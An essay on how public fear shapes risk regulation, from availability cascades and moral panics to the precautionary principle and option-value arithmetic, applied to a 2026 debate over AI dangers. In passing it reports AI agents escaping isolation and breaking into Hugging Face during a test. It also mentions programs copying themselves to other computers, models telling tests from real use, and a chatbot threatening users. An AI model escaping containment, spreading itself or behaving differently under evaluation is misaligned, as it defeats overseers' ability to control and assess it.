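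*A shocking experiment* (Berns, Capra and colleagues, 2007) reports a study in which 37 people received real shocks to the foot and chose between risks of further shocks, for example a one-in-six chance of a strong shock or a one-in-three chance of a milder one. The median γ, which describes how people weight probabilities, was 0.685, almost the same as for money, so fear of pain did not make these people ignore the odds. But they never faced a chance smaller than one in six, and they had already been through 120 rounds with the shocks before they chose, so the result may not apply to an unlikely danger that nobody has experienced.

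Rottenstreich and Hsee also reported that emotion distorts hopes. In their experiment, 70% of people preferred a kiss from a favorite film star to $50 when they had a 1% chance of getting either, but only 35% did when they were certain to get what they chose. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this experiment with 7,218 people. They found that 47% preferred the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction. They did not repeat the shock experiment.

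Sunstein asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. A tenfold higher risk raised the average offer from $71 to $194 when the question described the cancer plainly, and from $133 to $241 when it described the cancer as gruesome and painful. The second increase was proportionally smaller, as he had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports stronger evidence from two experiments. A tenfold difference in a vividly described cancer risk did not change what people would pay, and people wanted the same compensation for a 1% chance of a shock as for a certain one.

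It is well established that people give small risks too much weight, but less certain that strong emotion makes them ignore probability almost completely. Sunstein cites research in which people found nuclear waste far more threatening than radon, even though both carried the same risk. Their outrage about nuclear waste affected their answers about as much as a 4,000-fold increase in the risk. Reassurance may not help, because talking about a remote danger makes it easier to imagine, even when most of the talk is experts explaining how unlikely it is.

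Sunstein applies the same reasoning to hope and points out that lotteries sell tickets by getting people to picture winning. An investor who pictures AI curing cancer may be just as careless about the odds as a voter who pictures it killing everyone.

### How a fear spreads

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Kuran and Sunstein explained how one person's mistake can spread to a whole society. They defined an availability cascade as a self-reinforcing process in which a belief seems more plausible the more people express it. One of their main examples was Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer.

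A cascade usually begins with an event that attracts attention. In February 1989 the television program *60 Minutes* reported that Alar could cause cancer, especially in children. Few parents could judge the toxicology, so many took other people's alarm as evidence. When several large school districts stopped serving apples, unsure parents had a new reason to worry, and when those parents refused to buy apples, they gave their neighbors a reason too. Kuran and Sunstein call this part of the process an informational cascade.

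Other people join in to protect their reputations. A school principal who doubts that apples are dangerous may still take them off the menu because she does not want to be accused of poisoning children. Her silence makes agreement look wider than it is, which Kuran and Sunstein call a reputational cascade. Activists, officials, journalists and companies can also deliberately start or prolong a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein call those who do this availability entrepreneurs, and their motives may be selfish or unselfish. Some companies publicize unusually large damages awards to build support for limits on lawsuits. By the time legislators consider the matter, nearly everyone they hear from may hold the same view. Alar's manufacturer stopped selling it for use on food within four months of the broadcast.

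An informational cascade destroys most of the advantage that Condorcet saw in large numbers of independent judges. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed why in 1992 with a model in which people decide one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones chose but not what they knew. Suppose that each person's own information is right 60% of the time, and that people rely on it when the other evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two people both decide that a chemical is dangerous, the third should agree with them even if her own information suggests that it is safe. Everyone after her should do the same. The chance that the crowd settles on the wrong answer is

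0.4² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.31

For the majority of 101 independent judges, it was only about 2%.

Everyone in this model behaves sensibly, and the crowd is right 69% of the time. Kuran and Sunstein agree that following others can be rational. They list the struggle for black civil rights and the fall of communism among their examples of cascades, and they say that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Even the Alar case is disputed. The US Environmental Protection Agency considered the chemical a probable cause of cancer and was already moving to ban it, and the main disagreement was over the size of the risk.

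A fear that spread through a cascade may be justified, but the number of people who share it is poor evidence of that. If fifty newspapers repeat one Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI has a greater than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade, their readers still have only one estimate.

The technology investor Marc Andreessen called the theory in *Availability Cascades* the most important idea he had come across in 20 years. His firm has helped fund Leading the Future, the political network that opposed Alex Bores. Kuran and Sunstein's definition of an availability entrepreneur would also cover an investor who spends money to draw attention to the costs of regulation.

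### Moral panics and technology panics

The sociologist Stanley Cohen studied a similar process in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). Over the Easter weekend of 1964, young people from two groups known as Mods and Rockers scuffled in the English seaside town of Clacton and broke some windows. National newspapers described a day of terror. Cohen traced how reporters exaggerated the damage, the police and courts then reacted to the reports, and politicians demanded tougher penalties. Other teenagers learned from the publicity how Mods and Rockers were supposed to behave on the next holiday weekend.

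The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later listed five signs of a moral panic: widespread concern, hostility toward a group, broad agreement that the threat is real, a reaction out of proportion to the harm, and a sudden rise and fall. Disproportion is the hardest to establish for AI. Cohen could compare the headlines with the damage in Clacton, but nobody can make that comparison for a catastrophe that has not happened. Cohen later wrote that calling something a moral panic does not mean nothing happened.

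New technologies have often caused alarm. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) compared recent worries about smartphones with earlier ones about novels and radio. In 1941 a researcher reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Orben describes a cycle in which parents and politicians worry about a new technology and ask psychologists to investigate. The psychologists have no general theory to build on, so they start over each time. Before they can give useful answers, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead.

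This history is weaker evidence than it seems about a danger that could end civilization, because nobody would be left to look back on it if civilization had ended. Skeptics often use it as a reason to relax. A *No sacred cows* column in The Spectator Australia argued that every new technology since the printing press has caused panic among elites, "yet the world still turns". Orben's complaint is that the cycle delays policies that would help societies benefit from technology, not that the worries are groundless. That is a reason to improve research rather than to ignore the next alarm.

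### Letting experts set priorities

If frightened voters are poor judges of risk, one solution is to give more power to officials who don't depend on them. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, made this case in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He described a lawsuit over a New Hampshire waste dump that was already mostly clean. The parties were fighting over whether to spend another $9.3 million to burn the remaining polluted soil. Burning it would increase the number of days a year that children could safely eat small amounts of dirt there from 70 to 245, but no children played at the site because it was a swamp.

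Breyer blamed a vicious circle in which public alarm leads Congress to write rigid laws, agencies fill gaps in the science with very cautious assumptions, and their warnings alarm the public further. He proposed a small group of experienced civil servants with enough independence and authority to compare risks across the whole government. They could move money from cleaning up the New Hampshire soil to something like vaccination, where it would save more lives.

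Sunstein came to a similar conclusion in *The Laws of Fear* (2001), a review of Slovic's work on risk, where he wrote that sensible law will follow "statistical evidence, not ordinary people". He and Kuran had earlier suggested more modest changes, such as expert review of regulations, a public website with reliable information about risks, and more use of cost-benefit analysis. They said these safeguards would not necessarily lead to more regulation or to less.

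Cost-benefit analysis compares what a rule would cost with the harm it would prevent. It works well for car safety because officials can count crashes. Suppose a testing rule for AI would cost $1 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. If that chance is one in 1,000, the rule is worth $5 billion a year and officials should adopt it. If it is one in 100,000, the rule is worth only $50 million a year and they should reject it. Nobody has the data to choose between those two probabilities. Sunstein himself grants that when people cannot assign a probability, they may do well to focus on the worst case.

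An agency protected from public pressure could still act quickly. If Congress gave it the power to order tests of a new model, it could order them within days, while a legislature that answers to voters might argue for years. Breyer and Sunstein's argument is about who should decide, and an expert agency that considered the danger serious could act faster than the public had asked.

### "Panic" and "hoax" in 2026

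Complaints about panic began before the September 2026 alarm. *Stop the AI Panic* (2026), a RealClearWorld commentary from February, criticized the people issuing warnings for rarely explaining how a disaster would happen. Its example was Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who had left Anthropic and warned that "the world is in peril". This is a reasonable objection to a vague warning, but some of the September warnings were much more specific.

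President Trump went further, writing on September 14 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In the same post he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He added that China would do nothing to hold AI back, that Google was planning a large plant in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States, and that AI would be the greatest engine of economic development in history.

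If executives are asking for rules that would ruin them, that is some reason to believe they are worried, since people seldom tell lies that would hurt them. They might instead want rules that would hurt smaller rivals more, but Trump did not make that argument. His points about China, Google and economic growth concern the drawbacks of slowing down, and they would be just as true if the danger were real.

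Josh Hammer (2026), in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, praised Trump's post as an example of leadership. He cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI could "destroy humanity." He blamed the industry's leaders for frightening people. Hammer quoted Burke's speech to the voters of Bristol and contrasted Abraham Lincoln, who appealed to natural right, with Stephen Douglas, who wanted local majorities to decide whether to allow slavery. He wrote that majorities had also supported eugenics and forced sterilization. He did not reject all regulation, and agreed that AI models should not tell a troubled girl how to harm herself.

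Majorities have been wrong, as Hammer says. But scientists and other experts promoted eugenics, and the US Supreme Court upheld forced sterilization in 1927, so eugenics counts at least as much against relying on insulated elites. The poll is also weak evidence of panic, because someone who thinks the chance of disaster is one in a thousand can truthfully say that AI has the potential to destroy humanity. Burke wanted representatives to use their judgment after hearing the arguments, but Hammer calls the panic baseless without examining the evidence about what AI systems can do.

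Hammer also called the AI warnings a form of "digital COVID". Michael Lind's *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026) makes the same comparison. But Covid killed millions of people, so the comparison shows at most that governments can respond badly to a real danger.

Most of Lind's case does not depend on Covid. He argues that there is no "one" AI to regulate, only tools with uses in medicine, commerce, national security and other fields, and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with each use. He cites Trump's promise on September 19 to look for "BAD" using the existing criminal and civil justice system, and a similar statement by Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Joe Biden. Khan wrote that prosecutors can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous products. But she also said governments should pursue new efforts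 while enforcing existing laws, so she agrees with Lind less than he suggests.

Lind's approach suits a program that screens job applicants, because employment law already covers the harm. It suits a general-purpose model less well, since that model can both screen applicants and break into a power company's network. Courts also act mostly after the damage is done. The prospect of a lawsuit gives a company too little reason to be careful if it could cause $2 trillion of harm but has only $500 billion in assets to pay for it.

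Andrew Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, takes the most moderate position of these writers. He considers anxiety about AI rational but the September debate "absurd and irresponsible". He thinks the public should treat people who work on frontier AI as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". He notes that in 2019 OpenAI researchers, including Dario Amodei, thought the GPT-2 model might be too dangerous to release, and that in 2025 Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs. Sharp also lists obstacles that frightening scenarios leave out: making a biological weapon is very hard, several people have to approve a nuclear launch, and banks keep offline backups.

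The obstacles are the best part of Sharp's argument, because experts can check each of them. GPT-2 proved fairly harmless, which is a good reason to discount later warnings from the people who warned about it, but it was also far less capable than the models of 2026. Sharp calls the fears of AI leaders vague and impossible to disprove, but one of the warnings he quotes is quite precise. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Researchers can test whether models are getting closer to that capability.

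Sharp also plays down an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. He is right that the damage was limited, but that does not show that companies can keep such agents isolated. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 supposedly isolated agents took part.

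These commentators are in an awkward position if they also rely on Breyer and Sunstein, who wanted experts to correct a public that feared small risks too much. In September 2026, many of the alarming statements came from people who build the technology, and skeptics told the public not to trust them. The skeptics have good reasons for doubt, including the companies' financial interests, but they then need other experts who can judge frontier models. An independent agency could do that only with access to the models.

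### Values or mistakes?

In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) accused Sunstein of treating disagreements about values as mistakes. They argued that people tend to see an activity as dangerous if it conflicts with their idea of a good society, a tendency they call cultural cognition. Someone who cares most about equality may readily believe that a chemical plant endangers its neighbors, while someone who admires private enterprise may doubt it. An agency that considers only deaths and dollars leaves out much of what these people are arguing about. In a further response, *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) said that cultural outlooks also influence experts' assessments.

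Careful calculation does not necessarily remove the disagreement either. In a later study that the Cultural Cognition Project (2016) traces back to this debate, Kahan and his colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans a table of numbers. Some had to work out whether a skin cream worked, and others whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question, but on the handgun question they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success.

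Kahan and his colleagues also offered what they considered the best defense of Sunstein. If the government argues about risk in the dry language of costs and benefits, it may avoid an open fight over whose way of life the law endorses.

Their theory fits AI only partly. It implies that opposing cultural groups would disagree about the danger, but Hammer reports that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans think AI could destroy humanity. Values matter to questions such as whether a machine should replace a teacher or who should control the most powerful models, but they have no bearing on factual questions, such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Sunstein accepts that people may reasonably care about concerns such as an unfair distribution of risk, but he insists that many disagreements between the public and experts come from ignorance of the facts or neglect of probability.

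### What emotions can tell people

The Dutch philosopher Sabine Roeser objects to the assumption that reason and emotion are opposites. In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018) she argues that feelings such as sympathy, indignation and responsibility help people notice what is morally important about a risk. If someone feels indignant that a company tested a dangerous product on people without telling them, they have noticed a lack of consent, which a table of expected deaths would not show. Roeser draws on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion. These patients still reasoned well on tests but made terrible decisions about their own lives.

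Roeser thinks that emotions can be wrong, and that people can correct them with facts, argument and other emotions. A parent who is afraid of AI might feel differently after thinking about patients it could help. Sunstein agrees that emotions usually rest on some thinking, so his view is closer to Roeser's than it first seems.

A government may learn from public fear that people would regard losing control of AI as terrible, and from public indignation that they consider it unfair for a few companies to take the risk. But it can't learn from either emotion whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 0.001%. Officials would miss part of what is at stake if they ignored these emotions, but they still need specialists to estimate the odds.

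### Dangers that have never struck

The same psychology can produce too little fear. Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out that the availability heuristic pushes people toward inaction when they cannot recall a relevant event. The people on the flood plain who did not buy insurance made this mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in a 2008 essay on biases and global catastrophes that people who judge by memory will tend to think human extinction impossible, because nobody alive has experienced it.

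Research on insurance suggests that people treat a risk below a certain level as zero and pay far too much to avoid one above it. When researchers told people the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. One person may be sensible to ignore such a small risk on one trip, but a government has to think about everyone. In a population of 200 million, a one-in-500,000 risk of death would mean about 400 deaths.

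Most of the vivid images people have of AI disasters come from films. Someone who pictures a robot with a gun may worry a great deal about AI and never think about a program that quietly copies itself to other computers. As a result, the public could be too afraid of some dangers from AI and not afraid enough of others. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What*, argues that availability, or how easily examples come to mind, often determines which risks people take precautions against. This is a good reason not to let public attention decide which AI risks a government deals with first.

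The case against governing by fear is not a reason to think that AI's risks are small. If people would be about as alarmed by a false danger as by a real one, their alarm gives a government very little information either way. Explaining why the public is afraid does not show that AI is safe, so skeptics still have to answer the specific claims about botnets, pathogens and agents that escape control. The public also still has a claim to a say in how much danger is acceptable and who should bear it.

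## The case for acting early whatever the public feels

Supporters of early action think governments should respond to AI's risks according to how serious those risks are, whatever the public feels. An engineer who finds a crack in a dam should order repairs even if the people downstream are calm, since they may not have been told about it. If they are frightened, their fear doesn't make the crack any wider. Supporters would therefore want governments to test advanced models even if voters had never raised the subject, and they would oppose rules against a harmless technology however many people demanded them.

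Supporters of early action want governments to move quickly because AI changes faster than the law. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

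Rapid change alone does not justify a law, since harmless technologies can change quickly too. Supporters of early action must also show that the danger is serious, and they need a rule for deciding how much evidence is enough.

### Rio and Wingspread

The precautionary principle is a family of rules which all hold that a lack of full proof is no reason to delay guarding against a serious danger. The idea became popular in environmental policy because governments had often waited too long. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

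The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed on at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" should not treat gaps in the science as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". A government can still refuse to act for other reasons, such as that the threat is minor or the remedy costs too much.

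In January 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference center in Wisconsin and wrote a more demanding version of the principle. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if the harm would not be serious. It calls for precautions even where scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

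The Rio version would stop a legislature from rejecting AI safety tests merely because scientists disagree about the risk. The Wingspread version would require a company to show that a new model was safe before releasing it. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that computer scientists could not yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system would avoid particular harmful behaviors. A government that applied the Wingspread version strictly would therefore ban new frontier models.

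The Wingspread Statement also calls for the process to be open and democratic and to include the people who might be harmed. On this view, the danger should trigger a decision, and the public should then help make it.

### When to prepare for the worst case

Some philosophers interpret precaution as maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows why this is often too cautious. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields either 15 or 5. Following maximin means choosing the first, and so giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

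The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold. He adapted them from the work of John Rawls.

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

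The probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate, as some opponents of early action stress. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that there is no past data for calibrating such predictions. But much more is known about fraud and fake sexual images, which are already common, and governments can weigh the costs and benefits of most rules against these harms in the usual way.

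Gardiner's demand for realism keeps people from taking precautions against just anything they can imagine. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster says a doom scenario should reach a minimum level of plausibility before people take precautions against it, which the philosopher Henry Shue calls the "anti-paranoia requirement". AI-assisted cyberattacks easily meet it. Britain's prime minister said AI had enabled an attack that was still shutting people out of the benefits system on its fourth day (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*).

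The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding one. Fears about loss of control are based on experiments and incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. These make the danger plausible enough to consider, although an agent that can break into another company's platform is still far from being able to end civilization.

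Human extinction is unacceptable on almost any view. But maximin favors caution only if the cautious option has a better worst case. If slowing down in the United States let a dictatorship build the most powerful AI and dominate everyone else, both options could end in disaster, and the government would have to decide which disaster was worse.

Gardiner's condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Patients with such a disease care a great deal about the gains and would have good reason to oppose a ban lasting decades. But a safety test that delayed each model by a few weeks would preserve almost all the gains. Gardiner's conditions therefore support brief checks much more strongly than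 a halt.

The philosopher Greg Bognar thinks that maximin is unnecessary. He argued in 2011 that people who know nothing about the probabilities can treat all outcomes as equally likely and choose the option that is best on average, and that in Gardiner's cases this leads to the same choice as maximin. With AI, the result would depend on how someone lists the outcomes. The chance of catastrophe is 50% if the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 75% if it is "pathogen", "cyberattack", "loss of control" and "no catastrophe". Sven Ove Hansson calls this kind of mistake the tuxedo fallacy because it treats the world like a casino with known odds.

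### Choices that nobody can undo

The British writer David Collingridge described the basic difficulty of deciding when to control a technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but does not know which effects to worry about. When motor cars were new, for example, a British royal commission worried most about the dust they raised from unpaved roads. By the time a technology's harm is obvious, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

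Something similar may be happening with AI. A small number of models already underlie services in health care, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues note that fixing a model after release disrupts the services that use it. Collingridge recommended choices whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. His advice supports early rules that legislators can easily revise, and argues against relying on an AI system that nobody could switch off.

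The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 how to include irreversibility in a calculation. Suppose that a dam would be worth 60. Leaving the valley alone would be worth 100 if it contains a valuable species and nothing if it does not, and the chances are even. Preserving the valley is then worth 50 on average, so a government that had to decide once and for all should build the dam. But suppose that a survey will settle the matter within a year, and that the delay would reduce the dam's value to 55. The government can keep the valley if the survey finds the species and build if it does not, which is worth

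0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 55 = 77.5

Waiting is better than building immediately by 17.5, because a government can still build after waiting but cannot restore the valley after building. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Both sides of the AI debate can use this argument. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, it cannot recall the copies, so withholding the weights has option value. Delaying a law also has option value, because laws are hard to reverse after agencies have hired staff and companies have reorganized to comply. But a law is far less permanent than extinction. The European Union postponed important parts of its AI Act within two years of the Act's entry into force.

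### How likely must the danger be?

To see how these considerations combine, suppose that an early rule would cost 10 a year and completely prevent a harm of 1,000, and that the danger is real with probability *p*. If the government waits a year, it will learn whether the danger is real, but if it is, there is a 50% chance that the harm happens during that year.

Only the first year matters to the choice, because from the second year on the government will have the rule if the danger is real and drop it if not, whether or not it acted early. Acting early costs 10, and waiting costs an expected 0.5 × *p* × 1,000, or 500*p*. The government should therefore act early if *p* is more than 2%. This holds even if the danger is probably not real, because guarding against a danger that does not exist costs much less than failing to guard against a real one.

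Now suppose that the government cannot repeal a needless rule for ten years. If the danger is real, acting early still costs an extra 10, but if it is unreal, the rule wastes 100. The average cost of acting early is 10*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 − 90*p*. The two choices are equally good when

100 − 90*p* = 500*p*

which gives a *p* of about 17%. A danger with a 5% chance of being real would justify the rule that the government can repeal after a year but not the one that lasts ten.

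More generally, if a rule costs *c* a year and prevents a share *e* of a harm *H*, if *s* is the chance that a real danger strikes during the year of waiting, and if a needless rule lasts *T* years, the government should act early when *p* is greater than

*cT* / (*seH* + *c*(*T* − 1))

| Assumption | Rule repealable after one year | Rule fixed for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2% | 17% |
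| Harm is twice as bad | 1% | 9% |
| Rule costs twice as much | 4% | 29% |
| Rule prevents only a fifth of the harm | 10% | 53% |

Legislators can lower the threshold by making a law easier to end. A law that expired after two years unless renewed would need a *p* of only about 4%. They can do little to lower the threshold for a rule that barely works. If such a rule prevented a fifth of the harm and stayed in force for ten years, *p* would have to be above 50%.

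The numbers are invented, and the most doubtful assumption is that the government will learn the truth by waiting a year. If it would learn nothing in that year, waiting has no option value.

### What public opinion can change

Some of the quantities in the example depend on values, so the public has a legitimate claim to influence them. People might consider a disaster twice as bad as officials had assumed, which would lower the thresholds to 1% and 9%. Or they might care more about losing cheap medical advice than officials had realized, which would increase the estimated harm from the rule and so raise the thresholds.

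They might also want the government to be more cautious than simple averages imply. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two grounds for this. One is ambiguity aversion, or deciding as if the probabilities were unfavorable when nobody can state them precisely. If specialists placed *p* between 0.5% and 5%, an ambiguity-averse government would use 5% and adopt the rule that it could repeal after a year. The other is risk avoidance, or giving worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known, as people do when they insure their houses.

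Public alarm should change *p*, the probability that the danger is real, only if people are more likely to become alarmed about a real danger than about a false one. Suppose that officials put *p* at 10%, and that the public is twice as likely to become alarmed if the danger is real. Alarm then doubles the odds that the danger is real, from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, and *p* rises to about 18%. This would justify even the rule that lasts ten years. But if the public would be just as alarmed by a false danger, *p* should stay at 10%. In that case calm isn't evidence either, so officials should not relax because people have lost interest.

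### Does precaution forbid everything?

Cass Sunstein mainly objects that a strong precautionary principle would rule out every possible choice. In a 2005 book he described the principle as a demand to regulate every possible threat to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Nearly everything a government does carries such a risk. If it permits a medical model, someone may die from following the model's advice, but if it blocks the model, people may die of illnesses the model would have caught. Banning AI that finds software flaws would keep it from criminals, but also from the people who repair hospital computers. Sunstein thinks the availability heuristic leads people to overlook this problem.

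He thinks weaker versions, such as Rio's, are consistent but would change nothing, because they only rule out waiting for absolute proof, which no sensible government does anyway.

The economist Alan Randall replies that few people hold the strong principle Sunstein attacks. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of regulating and of not regulating are rarely equal. Randall agrees that a precaution should not increase the overall threat. The philosopher Daniel Steel defends the weaker versions by arguing that they rule out some methods of deciding. For example, officials could not shelve an AI testing rule because their cost-benefit analysis needs a probability that nobody has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that governments have used missing proof as a reason for inaction. The weaker principle is therefore not as empty as Sunstein thinks.

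Sunstein's objection defeats the Wingspread rule if governments take the rule literally and apply it to small harms. The objection does not affect the calculation with *p*, which includes the downsides of both acting and waiting. Sunstein himself has supported special precautions against catastrophes.

### Waiting for better evidence

Other critics want evidence-based AI policy, and Casper and colleagues quote three examples. When Gavin Newsom vetoed California's safety bill in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep the existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote in a 2024 article that "highly committal policy"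 should require strong evidence of the risks.

A legislature that acts out of fear can regulate the wrong thing. Suppose it fears AI-designed pathogens and restricts chatbots, but the hardest part of making a pathogen turns out to be obtaining the DNA. The law would inconvenience millions of people, stop almost nobody and persuade voters that the problem was solved. A rule requiring DNA suppliers to check their customers would have worked against terrorists whether or not they used AI.

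Laws also become outdated when legislators write them too soon. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate chapter on general-purpose models, and negotiators had to add one after ChatGPT appeared. Some laws cover models based on how much computing power was used to train them. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which such thresholds may miss. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly argued that the definitions of AI in American bills may not fit future models.

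Most supporters of evidence-based policy want governments to act. They recommend outside tests before a model's release, reports of harm after it, and more public information about companies' safety practices. They also want legal protection for independent researchers, who may break a company's terms of service when they test its safeguards. Some suggest agreeing in advance on how to respond to particular findings, which people could do even if they disagree about whether a danger will ever appear.

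Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. The report makes no policy recommendations, but its explanation of why evidence arrives slowly weakens the case for simply waiting. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes reliable testing before release harder. Developers also keep much of what they know about their models private. Standard tests can miss serious failures too. In one study, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

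Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is also biased. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Harms that are easy to measure get more attention than subtle ones, and a disaster that has not happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth flight. Casper and colleagues also note that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had industry ties that it did not list. Those ties are a reason to check the article's argument, but they don't refute it.

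Some advocates of early action compare certain calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's campaign against regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who broke with the company, wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, since many people who ask for proof are sincere. The comparison is also imperfect. Large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the mid-1960s, so the industry was denying existing evidence, whereas much of the evidence on the worst AI risks is still missing.

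The most useful part of their reply is the distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers do their work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

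The worked example supports acting early if process rules cost little. Suppose a reporting rule costs 1 a year and prevents nothing directly, but gives enough warning to halve the chance that a real danger strikes first, from 50% to 25%. The rule is worth adopting if *p* is above 0.4%, or above about 4% if a needless rule would last ten years. A legislator who thought a catastrophe quite unlikely could therefore vote for it. The state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois are mostly of this kind.

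Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which is probably too optimistic. Officials need time and expertise to read the reports, and companies may learn to write reports that reveal little. Process rules may also lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

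Companies that ask for evidence should be willing to help produce it. According to Linford, the White House abandoned a draft order for 90-day federal safety tests of advanced models in May 2026 after the industry objected. A company might reasonably object to a 90-day delay, but it could not then complain that the government lacked test results.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with both the urgency and the target. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. If hospitals, banks and power companies adopt AI at a similar pace, a sudden improvement in models will not change the world as suddenly, and people will have time to notice and correct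 problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm, to restrictions on who may build powerful models. A request for a persuasive email can look the same to a model whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can filter out fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Restrictions become harder to enforce as more people learn to build capable models, and they concentrate power in a few companies, so a failure at one could affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be useful even if their own predictions were wrong, and want governments to invest in reducing uncertainty.

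Better security for hospital computers is a good example, because it would prevent ordinary attacks too. A government can pay for it without settling the value of *p*. The attack on Britain's benefits system also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since stronger defenses would have helped against hackers of any kind.

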